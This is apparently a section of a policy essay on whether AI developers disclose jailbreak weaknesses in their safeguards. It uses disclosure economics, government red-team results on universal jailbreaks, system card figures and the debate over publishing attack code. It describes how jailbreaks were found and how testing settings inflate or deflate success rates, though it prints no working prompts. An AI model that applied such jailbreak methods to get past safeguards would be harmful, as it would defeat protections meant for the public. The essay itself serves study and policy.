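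Other people seem fairly likely to find the same jailbreak, since anyone with an account can look for one and many do so for fun. Secrecy therefore probably protects less than it did for an obscure Unix program, which should raise the developer's estimate of *q*, the chance of an attack. The developer can also search its records for prompts like the reported one, whereas SCO couldn't see who was exploiting its flaws. But outsiders can't see those records, so they have to rely on the developer to tell them how often attackers have used a jailbreak.

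On balance, an AI developer has at least as much reason as SCO had to leave a weakness unrepaired, but hiding one is harder. A developer takes a risk if it claims that its public chatbot resists attacks that have already worked on it, because thousands of people will test the claim for free. The developer is much safer making a true claim based on an easy test.

### What buyers can infer from silence

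In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can prove how good its product is will struggle to stay silent, even if it would rather hide weaknesses, because buyers take silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers know that their safeguards stop 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks. Each can publish its true figure, with proof, or say nothing. If they all say nothing, buyers assume the average of 50%, so the developers at 90% and 70% gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the other three average 30%, so the one at 50% publishes too. The remaining two average 20%, so the one at 30% publishes. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the developer at 10% is silent, and buyers can infer its figure.

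The argument holds only if buyers can check the seller's claims, know that the seller has the information, and care about it. Each of these conditions is doubtful for robustness claims.

A developer with a weak safeguard can avoid both silence and an embarrassing number by publishing a true figure from an easy test. MetaSecAlign's developers reported such a figure, 2%, and a buyer had no way to tell it from a 2% reported for a strong defence.

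Buyers also don't know whether a silent developer has run a harder test. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of never having tested its safeguard. Untested developers have no result to publish, and their safeguards stop 50% of attacks on average. If the developers at 30% and 10% also stay silent, buyers' best guess for a silent developer is about 41%. Both do better by staying silent than by publishing, while the developer at 50% still publishes. A company that suspects its safeguard is weak also has a reason not to test it.

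Developers can also justify withholding details of a failure because those details may help attackers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says the section on safeguards summarizes a longer internal report that contains information attackers could use. The report probably does contain such information, but outsiders can't tell whether a given omission protects the public or OpenAI.

Finally, customers may not care much, since other people suffer most of the harm. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that users demand little transparency in either computer security or AI, because they can't judge the technology and the harms are hard to see. It concludes that institutions have to make up for the missing demand through regulation, outside testing or professional norms.

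### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute attacks the models itself, whereas CERT/CC had to rely on vendors to confirm a flaw. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

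The institute also measured how long its experts took, which is more informative than a list of successes. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known method and apply it. Six months later, the same task took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak on a newer system from either the same company or another. The institute named neither system. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

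The institute's testers attributed these differences mainly to how much effort and money each company had put into its safeguards. This is the report's best evidence on incentives. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, and in data from a public contest, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. If the testers are right, a weak safeguard is at least partly the result of a spending decision, which fits the account of the old vendors' incentives. Outsiders can't check this against the companies' budgets.

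The report identified the systems in its comparison only by letters, so it put little pressure on any one company. The institute also publishes results for named models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which took six hours, worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final repair because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so customers had only OpenAI's word that the defence had been fixed.

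These times probably make jailbreaking look easier than it is for criminals. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic said it gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came. OpenAI gave the UK institute the exact wording of its policies and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Both companies did this voluntarily. The institute has no legal power to demand access, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

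### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In its system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, and that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

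No software vendor of the 1990s is known to have published anything like this about a product on the day it went on sale. But the result appears on page 77 of an 80-page document. The introduction calls the safeguards OpenAI's most robust yet, and its list of the six most important points mentions the 700,000 hours of computing OpenAI spent searching for universal jailbreaks. The introduction doesn't mention that the institute broke the safeguards every time. OpenAI may also have had little choice about disclosing this, because the institute could have published the result itself, as it had for GPT-5.5.

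OpenAI's own search found a universal jailbreak that left the model's hacking skills almost intact. Without blocking, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI fixed the safeguards against it. The 0% covers only that attack. OpenAI also reported that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity examples in a difficult test set.

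OpenAI admitted less in its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and had taken measures against them, but it gave no number of jailbreaks, no success rate and no time. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

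The card disclosed much more about the older model. OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks on the models without their filters, and this table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

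The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had designed the attacks to get past earlier models, as it pointed out, and half of them came from an attack program that had also supplied training data. Still, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship only eight weeks earlier. *Path to Astra* cited the cybersecurity figures as evidence of progress. A developer with a replacement to sell has an obvious reason to publish the older model's weakness.

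The Astra card's section on jailbreak tests lists none by the UK institute. Readers can't tell whether the institute didn't test Astra's safeguards, tested them too late for the card, or got results that OpenAI left out. The first two explanations are innocent and quite plausible, so readers won't necessarily assume the worst, as they would with proper unravelling.

### Duties not to mislead

SCO broke no specific law by keeping its flaws secret. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which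 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an honest developer with a mediocre test, but perhaps not one that deliberately chose an easy test. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company that exaggerated how well its model resists a human hacker might therefore not break this law. Developers also don't have to report a jailbreak merely because someone has found one.

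SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the fines. Lubkin had no such protection when he posted about SCO, and his post was valuable because he worked there.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more detail. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign, but signing is the simplest way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. The reports go to officials, and the public gets a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. Regulators can therefore use the reports to catch misleading claims, as they can with the 24-hour warnings under the Cyber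 Resilience Act, but customers can't.

### Concealment, weak testing or honest uncertainty

When a safeguard turns out weaker than its developer claimed, the developer may have known and kept quiet, tested it badly, or tested it well but still been unable to give a reliable estimate of its strength.

There is little direct evidence of concealment. No engineer at an AI company is known to have published an admission like Lubkin's. The closest case is a complaint that Anthropic marked jailbreak reports as resolved while the prompts still worked, and it rests on one researcher's own test. But confidentiality agreements cover many of the people who would know, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence against concealment.

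Weak testing has much better support, mainly from the research defences that adaptive attacks broke even though their inventors had hidden nothing. Testing can be weak even when the attack is well chosen. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one known jailbreak method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 36 different settings and the same 100 harmful requests. The average setting succeeded on 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, but 43% of the requests worked with at least one setting. A developer that tried a single setting could in good faith publish a success rate of about 3%, while an attacker who tried them all would reach 43%.

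Incentives may still explain some weak testing. A team that finds a universal jailbreak a week before launch creates an expensive problem for its colleagues, so a company can end up with weak tests without anyone deciding to hide anything. In OpenAI's case, the 700,000 hours of computing and the decision to let outsiders see inside the safeguards are evidence against this.

Honest uncertainty explains some of the conflicting results at the largest companies. The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round before launch, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had repaired the reported jailbreaks between the two tests and the institute had inside information. Even a candid developer would struggle to summarize these results in one number. OpenAI said that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any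 model, and Anthropic said much the same when it released Fable 5.

Several kinds of evidence would help tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | Concealment | Weak testing | Honest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal results | Worse than the published figure | Match the published figure | Differ from one strong test to another |
| Effort an outsider needs to beat the claim | Could be large or small | Little, with known methods | A lot, or inside information |
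| What the developer does afterwards | Disputes the finding, or repairs the flaw and keeps the old figure | Corrects the figure and adopts the harder test | Points to a warning it had already published |

The internal results would settle most cases, but outsiders rarely see them. Medical researchers face a similar problem and register trials before running them, so that others notice if a result never appears. An AI developer could likewise give the UK institute a dated list of the attacks it plans to run on a new model, then publish the list with the results. Buyers would then know which tests the developer had run, and a missing result would again suggest a bad one. A developer could still register only easy tests, but anyone could see that from the list.

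### Publishing attack code

Outsiders can also expose weaknesses by publishing their attacks. Hall and colleagues defend the attack papers that security researchers routinely publish. They argue that a weakness exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it, so hiding the attack doesn't stop a criminal from finding it. Publication pushes the designers to repair their system and teaches other designers what to avoid. However, Hall and colleagues favour telling the developer first and the public later, rather than full disclosure, and they expect a good attack paper to offer some remedy or insight beyond the attack itself.

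Their best example is a flaw that nobody could fix. Companies and governments used to publish databases of personal information after removing names, assuming this made people anonymous. Some experts doubted it, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in data from Netflix, AOL and public registers. Researchers never found a way to make such data perfectly anonymous, and the data already published stayed public. The demonstrations still did good, because organisations became more careful about what they published.

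Critics reply that a jailbreak without a complete fix keeps helping attackers. Hall and colleagues mention a version of this objection that compares AI with biosecurity, where researchers are more reluctant to publish dangerous findings because the weaknesses are so hard to repair, but they don't answer it in detail. They answer the general worry about misuse by arguing that encryption and other privacy tools also help criminals but protect many more people. But encryption protects dissidents and journalists directly, while a working jailbreak protects people only if somebody uses it to improve a safeguard.

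Under the window-of-exposure inequality, publication reduces total harm only when it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases attacks. Publishing one particular prompt that works on a company's own service can meet this condition. The companies blocked the 2023 strings within days of publication, whereas Kuszmar's private report took weeks just to reach OpenAI.

Publishing a general attack method that nobody knows how to stop doesn't bring a fix sooner, so any increase in attacks makes publication the worse choice. Publication might still help in the long run if other researchers use the code to find a defence. Open-weight models are the worst case, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

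Each attack can also do more harm now. Zou and colleagues could reasonably publish their code for attacking the chatbots of 2023, but OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A public universal jailbreak for a model like that would be more dangerous than most of the exploits eEye or the L0pht released.

For the most capable models, then, the case against publishing working code is stronger than it was for software, even when the developer is slow to fix the problem. The case for publishing the fact of a jailbreak, with its date, what it unlocked and how long it took to find, is about as strong as it was for software. Researchers discredited anonymised databases by showing that they could identify people in them, and readers did not need the tools to be convinced. But readers have to trust whoever reports the jailbreak,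 and they may not trust a security company with a product to sell. A body like the UK institute could run the attack privately, confirm or reject the claim, and run it again after the repair.
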